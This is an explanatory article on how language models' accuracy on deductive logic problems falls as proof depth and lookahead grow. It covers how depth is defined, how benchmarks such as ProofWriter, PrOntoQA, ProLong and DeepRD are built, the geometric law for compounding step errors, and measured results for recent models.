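# How language models' reasoning accuracy falls with proof depth, and how prompting methods change it

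## Proof depth and how it is measured

Deductive reasoning draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Given one fact and one rule that applies to it, a current large language model almost always draws the right conclusion. Accuracy falls when a question requires many deductions in a row, each relying on the one before, and with enough steps it can drop to the level of guessing. Researchers measure this decline with artificial logic problems because a program can generate any number of them, at any length, and check every answer. How steep the decline appears depends a good deal on what researchers count as a step and what they accept as a correct response.

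### A four-step proof

Take a small problem about a laboratory. The one given fact is that Rosa is a trainee. The question is whether it is true or false that Rosa must wear goggles. There are seven rules:

1. Every trainee is a staff member.
2. Every staff member has a badge.
3. Everyone with a badge can enter the laboratory.
4. Everyone who can enter the laboratory must wear goggles.
5. Every trainee has a mentor.
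6. Everyone with a mentor files a weekly report.
7. Every visitor signs the register.

The proof uses the first four rules. Rosa is a trainee, so she is a staff member, so she has a badge, so she can enter the laboratory, so she must wear goggles. Each application of a rule is called a hop. Proof depth, four in this example, is the number of inference steps on the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion.

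In a simple chain, depth equals the number of rule applications. The two can differ when a rule has two conditions. If rule 3 also required safety training, and one further fact and rule established that Rosa had it, the proof would contain five rule applications. Its depth would still be four, because the training step is parallel to the badge steps. Some papers also report proof length, which *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) defines as the number of sentences from the problem that appear in the proof. The original goggles proof uses one fact and four rules, so its length is five.

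Rules 5, 6 and 7 are distractor rules, which play no part in the proof. Rule 7 adds little difficulty because nobody in the problem is a visitor. Rules 5 and 6 add more because they create a branch. Two rules apply to a trainee, so the branching at that point is two. Both rules give true conclusions, but only one leads towards the goggles.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far ahead a solver must look to choose correctly. Its measure, lookahead, is the number of rounds that a breadth-first search, which follows all routes outward one step at a time, must run before it is clear which next step leads to the goal. For Rosa, the first round reaches "staff member" and "has a mentor", and the second reaches "has a badge" and "files a weekly report". In the third, the staff route reaches the laboratory while the mentor route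 has run out of rules. Any route to the goal must therefore begin with "staff member", so the lookahead is three.

Without rules 5 and 6, only one rule applies to a trainee, so one round of search is enough to determine the next step, and the same is true at every later step. The lookahead is therefore 1, however long the chain is. A long chain without branches tests whether a model can stay accurate over many steps, but it hardly tests whether the model can search for the right path.

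Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had earlier defined lookahead as the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is smaller. That gives two for the goggles problem, one less than the search count. The two definitions agree when the wrong branch is at least as long as the right path, and Rameshkumar and colleagues build their branching problems that way. Under either definition, a problem's size is a poor guide to its lookahead, because a problem with many rules can still require almost no search. Saparov and colleagues found that randomly generated graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, with larger values exponentially rarer.

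### How the test sets are made

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, the dataset from which most later work descends. A program writes a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, then applies the rules layer by layer until nothing new follows, recording the proofs. It picks questions at each depth from 0, where the answer is a stated fact, up to a maximum of 5. Templates then turn the logic into English sentences such as "Big people are rough." The questions are balanced between true and false answers. Each provable statement is paired with its negation, which has the opposite answer, and the program adds an equal number of questions about statements that the theory does not prove. RuleTaker counts those statements as false, which is known as the closed-world assumption.

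A statement can have several proofs, so Clark and colleagues label it with the depth of the shallowest. Unprovable statements have no proof to measure, and papers handle them differently. RuleTaker gives them the depth at which the attempt to prove them fails. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses the layer at which forward search has nothing left to derive. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) puts most of them in a separate "N/A" row, which holds about 8,000 of the 20,000 questions in its deepest test set. A score "at depth 5" may therefore include unprovable statements in one paper but not in another.

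ProofWriter keeps RuleTaker's design and its maximum proof depth of five. It adds a full set of proofs for every provable question and an open-world version, in which the answer is "Unknown" if the theory neither proves nor refutes a statement.

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which has a tidier structure. The generator makes a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each a subtype of the next, and attaches properties to them. It assigns an individual to one category, moves 1, 3 or 5 hops up the chain, and asks whether the individual has the property attached to the category it reaches. Depth is the number of hops. The categories usually have invented names such as "wumpus", so that a model cannot answer using facts about cats and mammals from its training data. Although the chain has no side branches, a solver at a category with a property must still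 choose between concluding that the individual has the property and continuing up the chain.

When Saparov and He tested OpenAI's InstructGPT on PrOntoQA without distractors, it predicted the answers almost perfectly, which they traced to a shortcut. The property in the question appeared exactly once in the text, either with "not" or without, so the model could take the answer from that sentence without working through the proof. The generator therefore adds a distractor, a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category. In the goggles problem, "No gardener must wear goggles" would be a distractor.

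Later generators go much deeper:

- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, work backwards. Their program starts from several candidate conclusions, grows a proof tree of the chosen depth under each, and then breaks all the trees but one by removing or altering a premise. The model has to pick the conclusion that still follows.
- Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, write 2,400 problems in the logic programming language Prolog, at even depths from 0 to 22. Every rule belongs to the proof and no route is a dead end. The text grows from a median of 133 tokens (word fragments) at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, so a deeper problem is also a much longer read.
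- Rameshkumar and colleagues cover lookaheads from 2 to 800, with 2 to 16 branches at the start, and add unbranched chains up to depth 1,536. They pose each problem both as a bare list of links and in English. The English version asks only for the next step of the proof.
- Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, vary the number of sequential steps from 5 to 50 in three different sorts of task, one of which is tracking positions in space.

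### Labelled depth and required depth

If a generator builds a five-step proof, five steps are enough to reach the conclusion, but a shorter proof may exist. The number of steps also depends on which inferences count as one step. In PrOntoQA, a single hop goes from "every trainee is a staff member" and "Rosa is a trainee" to "Rosa is a staff member". Textbook natural deduction takes two steps, first applying the general rule to Rosa and then drawing the conclusion, so the goggles proof would contain eight steps instead of four.

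Other sets of inference rules can make proofs shallower. If a solver may merge two rules into one, it can combine rules 1 and 2 into "every trainee has a badge", combine rules 3 and 4 in the same way, merge the two new rules, and apply the result to Rosa. This still takes four inferences, but the depth is now three. In *Certify What You Plant*, Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026) describe a similar five-step chain that has 42 minimal proofs once merging is allowed, with no single step common to all of them.

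Juran and colleagues then audited existing test sets by counting mandatory steps, which are the steps every proof must contain under a stated set of rules. ProofWriter's depth labels are sound, since its depth-5 questions have 4.74 mandatory steps on average. The depth-5 questions in FLD×2, another generated set of deduction problems, have only about two. ProofWriter's weakness is that 85–90% of the facts in its theories are never used.

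When a model writes its own proof, nobody can set the depth in advance, because a goal can have more than one proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a goal for which Vampire, an automated theorem prover, produced a proof of depth 12, although the goal also has a direct proof of eight steps.

### Right answers and right proofs

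Answer accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning before it. Proof accuracy is the share in which every written step is valid and the conclusion follows. Suppose a model writes "Rosa has a mentor, everyone with a mentor must wear goggles, so the answer is True." If True is the right answer but the problem contains no such rule about goggles, the response counts toward answer accuracy but not proof accuracy.

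A model's answers can be much more accurate than its proofs, so answer accuracy alone can hide difficulty with depth. Tafjord and colleagues compared ProofWriter with PRover, an earlier proof generator, after training both on problems up to depth 5. At that depth, both gave the right answer 99.3% of the time, but PRover's proofs were correct for 65.1% of questions and ProofWriter's for 86.4%.

Published proof scores use different standards. Tafjord and colleagues required an exact match with one of the reference proofs. Saparov and He translated each sentence of a model's reasoning back into logic and accepted a proof if some path of steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if the text contained an invalid step elsewhere. They also distinguished valid steps from useful ones. They would call "Rosa has a mentor" valid but misleading, because it follows from the facts but leads away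 from the goal. Proof accuracy tracked answer accuracy fairly closely under their most permissive standard but not under their strictest, partly because models skip obvious steps, as people do.

A correct answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning when the question is unprovable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues looked at 84 problems of depth 22 that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had correctly called unprovable. The model identified the fact that was actually missing in only 34 of its reasoning summaries. This may be an undercount, because OpenAI does not release the full reasoning and some summaries gave no reason. But in 21 of the other summaries, the model blamed a fact that it could have proved.

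### Correcting for guessing

Random guessing scores 50% on balanced true-or-false questions. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) reports that accuracy on hard problems tends to level off at this chance baseline instead of falling to zero. Raw accuracy therefore overstates a model's reasoning ability most on the problems it handles worst.

The usual correction supposes that a model works out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with probability *c* of guessing right. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives

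*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

At depth 20 on the Prolog problems, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, the best result of the eight models tested. With *c* = 0.5, the corrected score is (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.34, or 34%. The same raw score on a multiple-choice test with four options would be 56% after correction, so raw percentages from tests with different baselines are not comparable. The correction also doubles the sampling error, from about 6.5 points either way to about 13 with 200 problems at each depth.

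The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks at random, but real failures are often lopsided. One of Clark and colleagues' models, trained only on looking up stated facts, scored 10.2% at depth 4 because it treated everything unstated as false. The correction turns that into about −80%, which is meaningless as a share of problems solved. A model that answers "unprovable" whenever it can't follow the proof is harder to detect. On a test split evenly between provable and unprovable questions, it gets all the unprovable ones right and all the provable ones wrong, and so averages exactly 50%. Scoring the two types separately would reveal this. Asking for the whole proof avoids most of the problem, since a model is very unlikely to guess a long proof by chance.

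### Five ways to pose the problem

Researchers can put the goggles problem to a model in several ways, and the choice affects how accuracy changes with depth. In direct answering, the model replies "True" or "False" without writing any steps. Chain-of-thought prompting has it write the steps in one sequence first: Rosa is a staff member, she has a badge, she can enter the laboratory, she must wear goggles, True. Self-consistency samples many such chains, a few of which may lead to the weekly report instead, and keeps the most common final answer. Tree-of-thought prompting has the model propose both "staff member" and "has a mentor" as next steps, score them, and continue from the more promising one, backtracking if needed. Planning-based prompting has the model choose a route before making any deductions, for instance by noting that goggles depend on laboratory access and access depends on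 a badge.

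## How step errors compound over a proof

Suppose a model gets each step of the goggles proof right 95% of the time. Of 100 attempts, 95 are correct after the first step, about 90 after the second, and about 81 after the fourth. Accuracy falls even though the fourth step is no harder than the first, because every step must be correct and each one introduces an error into 5% of the attempts that were correct until then.

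### The geometric law and the horizon

Step accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that a model gets the next step right when everything before it is right. The chance of getting *N* steps right in a row is the step accuracy at step 1, times the step accuracy at step 2, and so on up to step *N*. If errors are independent and step accuracy is constant, every factor in this product is the same, and

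*P*(correct) = *p*<sup>*N*</sup>.

This geometric law gives the probability of an error-free run. That equals the probability of a right answer only if the model never corrects its mistakes and never reaches the right answer by luck.

*N* counts all the steps in a proof, not its depth, so adding the safety-training requirement to the goggles problem lowers the predicted accuracy from 81% to 77%. The value of *p* depends on what counts as a step. If each hop is counted as two steps of natural deduction, *p* changes from 0.95 over four hops to about 0.975 over eight steps, and the predicted accuracy for the whole proof stays the same.

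*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that with an error rate of ε = 1 − *p*, accuracy over *N* steps is at most *e*<sup>−ε*N*</sup>. A model that makes one error per 100 steps therefore completes a 100-step proof at most 37% of the time. Even a very low error rate makes failure likely if the proof is long enough. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the example of a 1,023-step puzzle solution, for which one error per 1,000 steps leaves a 36% chance of success.

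The same law gives the horizon, *H<sub>s</sub>*, which is the number of steps at which the probability of an error-free run falls to *s*. Setting *p*<sup>*N*</sup> = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *N* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

*H<sub>s</sub>* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 6.6 steps |
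| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 13.5 steps |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about seven steps to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, adds more than 600. When *p* is close to 1, ln *p* is almost exactly −(1 − *p*), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, whether the rate falls from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, although the second improvement would be hard to detect in a test of single deductions.

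Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. The result also means that requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the horizon. At any step accuracy, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, as Toby Ord noted for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

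### LeCun's argument, and whether every token counts

The best-known pessimistic reading of the law comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) considered models that write one token at a time. If each token has probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that LeCun made the same case at New York University in September 2025.

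LeCun's slide cites *Faith and Fate* (2023), which proves a related result about algorithms that apply the same operation many times. If errors in that operation are independent, and wrong intermediate results rarely lead to the right output, failure becomes almost certain as the number of applications grows. Under these conditions, a model that uses long multiplication and sometimes fails when one number has a fixed length will almost always fail once the other number is long enough.

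The algebra in both cases is sound. The weak point in LeCun's version is that it counts errors per token, since a model can write "Rosa carries a badge" instead of "Rosa has a badge" without harming the proof. The slides give no measured value for *e*, and small differences in it greatly change the predicted accuracy. If a step takes 15 tokens, an error rate of 1% per token means a step accuracy of only 86%, far worse than current models achieve on a single deduction.

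Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a counterargument on this point. They divide the *n* tokens of an answer into *k* key tokens, which depend on distant context or settle something important, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. With separate error rates for the two groups,

*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>.

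Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 90 are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are never wrong. The chance of a correct answer is 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the number of key tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, *n*. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, accuracy falls as a power of length, which is much slower than exponential decay. If it grows like the square root of *n*, accuracy falls at a rate between those two. Accuracy levels off if *k* stops growing.

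The evidence supports the division into two groups better than the slow growth of *k*. The main measurement Arbuzov and colleagues cite is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. But if that share is stable, as they say, *k* grows in proportion to *n* and the decay is still exponential, only slower. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

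The idea that *k* levels off fits proofs particularly poorly. The model must pick a rule and apply it to the right thing at every hop, so a proof with twice as many hops has about twice as many decisive tokens. The argument is a good reason to count errors per step instead of per token, but it does not remove the exponent.

### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

Chapra and colleagues tested the geometric law directly in June 2026. Their benchmark has three tasks, each with a number of steps that runs from 5 to 50 in fives:

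- In the spatial task, the model tracks a 3×3 grid of numbers while it is rotated, shifted and has its corners swapped.
- In the symbolic pointer task, seven variables hold different digits. Each operation shifts the digits around or sets one variable using the values of two others.
- In the social logic task, each step adds an alliance or rivalry among ten agents. The model must work out every relationship that follows, and finally answer a question about one pair.

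Five models attempted 40 problems at each number of steps, for 6,000 trials in total. All five are well behind current models, and none is a reasoning model. The models had to write out the state after every step, and a program compared these states with the correct sequence. Chapra and colleagues then found the single value of *p* that best fitted each model's answer accuracy on each task.

| Fitted step accuracy | Spatial | Symbolic pointers | Social logic |
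|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | 0.500* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | 0.500* |

\* The lowest value that the fitting procedure allowed.

A model's step accuracy can vary widely between tasks. Claude's fitted values imply a 50% horizon of 53 steps on symbolic pointers, 9 on the spatial task and 5 on social logic. These figures are useful only if a single *p* describes the whole curve, which can be checked against the published scores.

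| Steps | Pointers, 0.987<sup>*N*</sup> | Pointers, Claude's score | Spatial, 0.929<sup>*N*</sup> | Spatial, Claude's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 97.5% | 69% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 88% | 90% | 48% | 25% |
| 20 | 77% | 67.5% | 23% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 68% | 57.5% | 11% | 10% |
| 40 | 59% | 57.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 52% | 55% | 2.5% | 10% |

Each score comes from 40 trials, so the sampling error is often 10 to 16 points either way. The pointer scores stay within that range of the curve, but the spatial scores fall outside it, dropping much faster than the curve at first and then almost levelling off. For 10, 15 and 20 steps combined, the law predicts 42 right answers, and Claude gave 19. For 35 to 50 steps combined, it predicts 8, and Claude again gave 19.

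Chapra and colleagues state that the law explains more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on these two tasks and that the residuals show no pattern. The share calculated from Claude's published scores is about 85% on the pointer task but only about 25% on the spatial task.

Other models also depart from the law on pointers. DeepSeek scored 37.5% at 5 steps, where its fitted value predicts 79%, and 52.5% at 20 steps. The rise could be chance, but the gap at 5 steps is too large to be chance. Gemini's scores were also low and nearly flat, at 55% for 5 steps and 42.5% for 20. Both patterns suggest these models failed many trials for some reason unrelated to length, such as misreading one type of operation.

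On social logic, Claude's fitted horizon of 4.7 steps is shorter than the shortest problem in the test. Claude scored 35% at 5 steps, which alone implies a step accuracy of 0.81 and a horizon of 3.3 steps. A few correct answers on problems of 25 or more steps raised the fitted horizon. The steps in this task also become larger as the network of relationships grows. The average response used about 26 tokens per step on 5-step problems and 86 on 50-step problems, so there is little reason to expect a constant *p*.

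Across the benchmark, 14.5% of right answers followed a wrong written sequence. For Claude, the share was 8% on pointers, 21% on the spatial task and 56% on social logic. Chapra and colleagues examined 20 such cases from social logic and found no valid alternative route in any of them. Because the fits use answer accuracy, these answers raise the estimates of *p*. They may also account for part of the spatial tail. About 15 of Claude's 73 right answers on that task followed wrong sequences, though the published results do not show at which lengths.

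Chapra and colleagues also instructed Claude to restate every agent's beliefs after each operation. On 20 social logic problems of 15 steps, it scored zero with or without the instruction. They take this as a sign that prompting cannot raise the limit, but the evidence is weak, because a modest improvement would not have shown up on problems Claude already failed completely, and the instruction made responses only 6% longer. Another variant, which labelled each agent's position with a numbered slot, raised the score to 20%.

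### What happens when the assumptions fail

Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps makes departures from the law easy to see, because a constant step accuracy gives a straight line. The line bends differently depending on which assumption fails.

**Accuracy falls faster if the error rate rises with each step.** If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, accuracy is 67% after 20 steps and 17% after 50. With a constant 1% error rate, it would be 82% and 61%.

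Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found this kind of bend in repetitive tasks: shifting each letter in a string, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The geometric law fit none of their 19 curves. In each, accuracy stayed high for short tasks and then dropped faster than the law allows. Several formulas with two adjustable numbers fit the data about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also reject the law for arithmetic and similar tasks.

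Hou and colleagues then split the symbol-multiplication problems into parts and gave the model each part separately. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 50% rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Under the geometric law, splitting should not help, because two halves that each succeed with probability *p*<sup>*N*/2</sup> both succeed with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost many correct partial results when combining them. None of these tasks is a proof, but the experiment shows that the error rate can depend on how much a model does at once.

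Errors that cause further errors are different from a rising error rate. They cannot make an error-free run less likely, because the first mistake has already ruled one out. Chapra and colleagues nevertheless warn that true accuracy must fall faster than *p*<sup>*N*</sup> because one mistake corrupts later steps, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* makes a similar claim. For a given average error rate, clustered errors make an error-free run more likely. If two steps each fail 10% of the time, both succeed in 81% of attempts when the failures are independent and in 90% when they always occur together.

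The curve steepens only if later steps are less reliable than earlier ones even when all previous steps are correct. Sinha and colleagues found that some models were less accurate late in a long task even when the researchers replaced all earlier answers with correct ones.

**When a test mixes easy and hard problems, accuracy falls more slowly at large depths than a single step accuracy would predict.** Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 0.99 on half the problems in a test and 0.80 on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 64% at 5 steps, 41% at 20 and 30% at 50. A single step accuracy estimated from the 5-step score would predict 17% at 20 steps and 1% at 50. By 20 steps the model fails nearly all the hard problems, so almost all its successes are on easy ones. Its step accuracy therefore appears to rise with depth, although it stays constant on each problem.

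Claude's spatial scores have this general shape, but they cannot show whether a mix is the cause. A similar question has arisen over AI agents. Ord first proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, but later withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that scores from different tasks cannot separate a falling risk within each task from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Running the same task many times can separate them. The same test would work for proofs, but Chapra and colleagues ran each problem only once per model.

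Rising error rates and mixed difficulty bend the line in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out. Accuracy can therefore fit *p*<sup>*N*</sup> well, as Claude's does on symbolic pointers, even if step accuracy is not constant.

**Self-correction flattens the curve.** Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes replacing LeCun's model with one that has two states, on track and off track. Let *e* be the chance of going off track at each step and *r* the chance of getting back. The probability of being on track after *N* steps is then

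*r*/(*e* + *r*) + [*e*/(*e* + *r*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

When *r* is zero, this reduces to the geometric law. When *r* is above zero, accuracy levels off at *r*/(*e* + *r*) instead of falling to zero. A model with a 5% error rate per step and no self-correction has a 36% chance of being right after 20 steps and a 0.6% chance after 100. If the model has a 10% chance at each step of recovering from an earlier mistake, those figures become 68% and 67%.

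Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test against real systems, especially those with a program that checks each step. Assuming a constant *r* is generous, because a model has more to undo if it has built ten deductions on a false one than if it corrects the error immediately. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same kind of plateau for a model that repeatedly revises a finished answer. The level of that plateau depends on how often a revision corrects a wrong answer and how often it makes a right one wrong.

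Recovering from a mistake raises answer accuracy but doesn't make error-free runs more common. It also raises proof accuracy if the grading standard accepts a proof that contains a mistake and then a correct derivation, as Saparov and He's more permissive standard does, but not if every written step must be valid.

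## Measured accuracy at increasing depth

Measured accuracy often stays close to 100% at low depths and then drops towards the chance baseline, rather than following the geometric law. The depth at which it drops depends on the task as much as on the model. Several reasoning models from 2026 are near chance beyond depth 10 on one set of Prolog problems, while GPT-4o, an older and weaker OpenAI model, evaluates chains of ten Boolean operations almost perfectly.

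Researchers have only recently measured accuracy on proofs this deep. Most earlier tests stopped at about depth 5, and *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average depth of Multi-LogiEval, a 2024 benchmark, at 2.5.

### Prolog proofs to depth 22

The best curve of accuracy against depth for recent models comes from ProLong, a set of 2,400 Prolog problems that Al-Negheimish and colleagues published in October 2026. Each depth has 100 programs, and each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so guessing scores 50%. The generator makes the unprovable query by altering one fact that the proof needs. A standard Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

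All eight models scored close to 100% on shallow problems, and most approached 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept up with GPT-5.5 through depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and then declined to 67% at depth 20.

Most rules in these proofs have two or more conditions, and each condition may need its own proof, so the number of rules grows much faster than the depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues still describe the proofs as simple chains, because the solver never has to choose between two rules for the same conclusion.

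| Depth | Rules (median) | Facts (median) | Tokens of text (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 26 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 268 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,788 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,855 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 6,381 | 62,071 |

GPT-5.5 scores 34% at depth 20 after correction for guessing. Under the geometric law, that would imply a step accuracy of about 0.95 if the proof had 20 steps, but with about 1,820 rule applications it implies 0.9994. Both figures are rough, because the models do not guess at random.

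Most of the models become biased towards answering "unprovable" as depth increases. By depths 16 to 18, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 rarely give any other answer. GPT-5.5 has a milder form of the same bias. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its overall accuracy was close to 50%.

The reasoning behind these answers was often wrong too. When GPT-5.5 rejected a provable query, its reasoning summary typically began with the right approach but then wrongly described a necessary fact or rule as missing from the program. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly answered "unprovable", only 11% of its traces identified the missing fact. These counts come mostly from grading by GPT-5.5. The researchers checked 10% of its judgements on the wrongly rejected queries by hand.

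Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models in effect give up when a proof becomes too long to follow. Response lengths support this. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models averaged fewer than 20,000 output tokens at every depth, though the limit was 64,000. At depth 22, that is about eight tokens for each rule in the program, too few to write out every step of a provable query, so the models must have skipped steps or stopped early.

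The two Qwen3.5 models failed differently. Their responses kept getting longer as depth increased, and they often reached the 82,000-token limit before giving an answer, even at depth 10, where the problem itself takes only about 2,500 tokens. Part of their drop in accuracy is therefore due to the token limit.

### Proof depth and context length

In ProLong, proof depth and text length are so closely correlated (0.97) that the main results cannot separate their effects. In a statistical model fitted to those results, length accounts for almost all of the decline in accuracy, but the correlation makes that estimate unreliable.

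Al-Negheimish and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that tested several depths within the same program. They generated 50 programs of depth 10 and wrote a provable and an unprovable query at each even depth from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three smaller Qwen models, all with public weights, answered all 600 queries. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Depth | Accuracy when each depth has its own program | Tokens of text | Accuracy when all depths share a program of about 2,600 tokens |
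|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 133 | 86% |
| 2 | 99% | 197 | 83% |
| 4 | 98% | 351 | 77% |
| 6 | 90% | 690 | 77% |
| 8 | 84% | 1,329 | 75% |
| 10 | 70% | 2,543 | 68% |

Accuracy falls with both program length and proof depth. On depth-0 queries, which test only whether the program states a certain fact, accuracy fell by about 14 points when the program grew from 133 tokens to 2,600. With text length held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17 points. The estimated effects of length and depth were similar, and both were statistically significant.

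The experiment separates the effect of the proof from that of the surrounding text, but it does not separate the effect of depth from that of the number of steps. A depth-10 query still needs many more rules than a depth-4 query, so the 17-point drop reflects a larger proof as well as a deeper one. The experiment also leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two strongest models.

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with real documents, using 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. It defined depth as the longest chain of lookups and inferences that depend on one another. For four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, doubling the depth was associated with about the same loss of accuracy as doubling the length. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of either measure lowered the predicted score by only about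 1.6 points.

The depth labels in that study are uncertain because the two language models that reconstructed the reasoning behind each answer agreed on its depth for only 66% of the questions. Many of the questions are also shallow, with 35% requiring a single step. The results are correlations, so they support the Prolog experiment but are a weaker test.

### Search and unbranched chains

The Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD), which Rameshkumar and colleagues published in October 2025, varies how much search a problem needs, whereas ProLong never requires a choice between routes. In DeepRD's symbolic version, a rule such as "every trainee is a staff member" becomes a link between two numbers, and the model must find a path from a start number to a goal. A path always exists, and a response counts as correct only if the whole path is right, so guessing scores close to zero.

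On NLGraph, an earlier benchmark of this kind, the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 found the right path in 99% and 96% of the hard problems. But those problems have many links and require little search, with an average lookahead of at most about 1.8. On DeepRD, the accuracy of both models fell to zero as lookahead increased. The drop came at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and earlier when the start had more branches. OpenAI's larger o3 was tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

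Rameshkumar and colleagues call these drops abrupt. Their steepness can't be measured exactly, because each combination of lookahead and branching has only ten problems. Over such a wide range, accuracy can appear to drop abruptly even when the accuracy of each step is constant. If each step is 99% accurate, the geometric law gives an overall accuracy of 92% after 8 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512.

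In the English version, the model gives only the next step of the proof. This should be easier, but accuracy still falls sharply at lookaheads of about 16 to 32. It levels off near chance, which is 50% with two branches and 25% with four. GPT-4o appeared most accurate on the hardest problems because it answered in fewer than ten tokens on average, probably by guessing. DeepSeek V3, which wrote long justifications, did worse.

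Models also failed on unbranched chains, where there was nothing to search. On chains of up to 1,536 links, they were more accurate than on problems with two branches, but their accuracy still dropped quickly at large depths. All the models became nearly perfect when the links appeared in the order of the path.

That result rules out answer length as the cause of the models' failures, because the path on DeepRD is just as long when the links are in order. Critics of *The Illusion of Thinking*, an earlier study of reasoning models on puzzles, had objected that the models ran out of tokens. On DeepRD, however, R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their token limits, and they wrote less as the problems became harder. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models lack reasoning ability. A narrower reading is that the models struggle to find the right link in a long, shuffled list, since the ordered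 version removes that task and leaves something close to copying.

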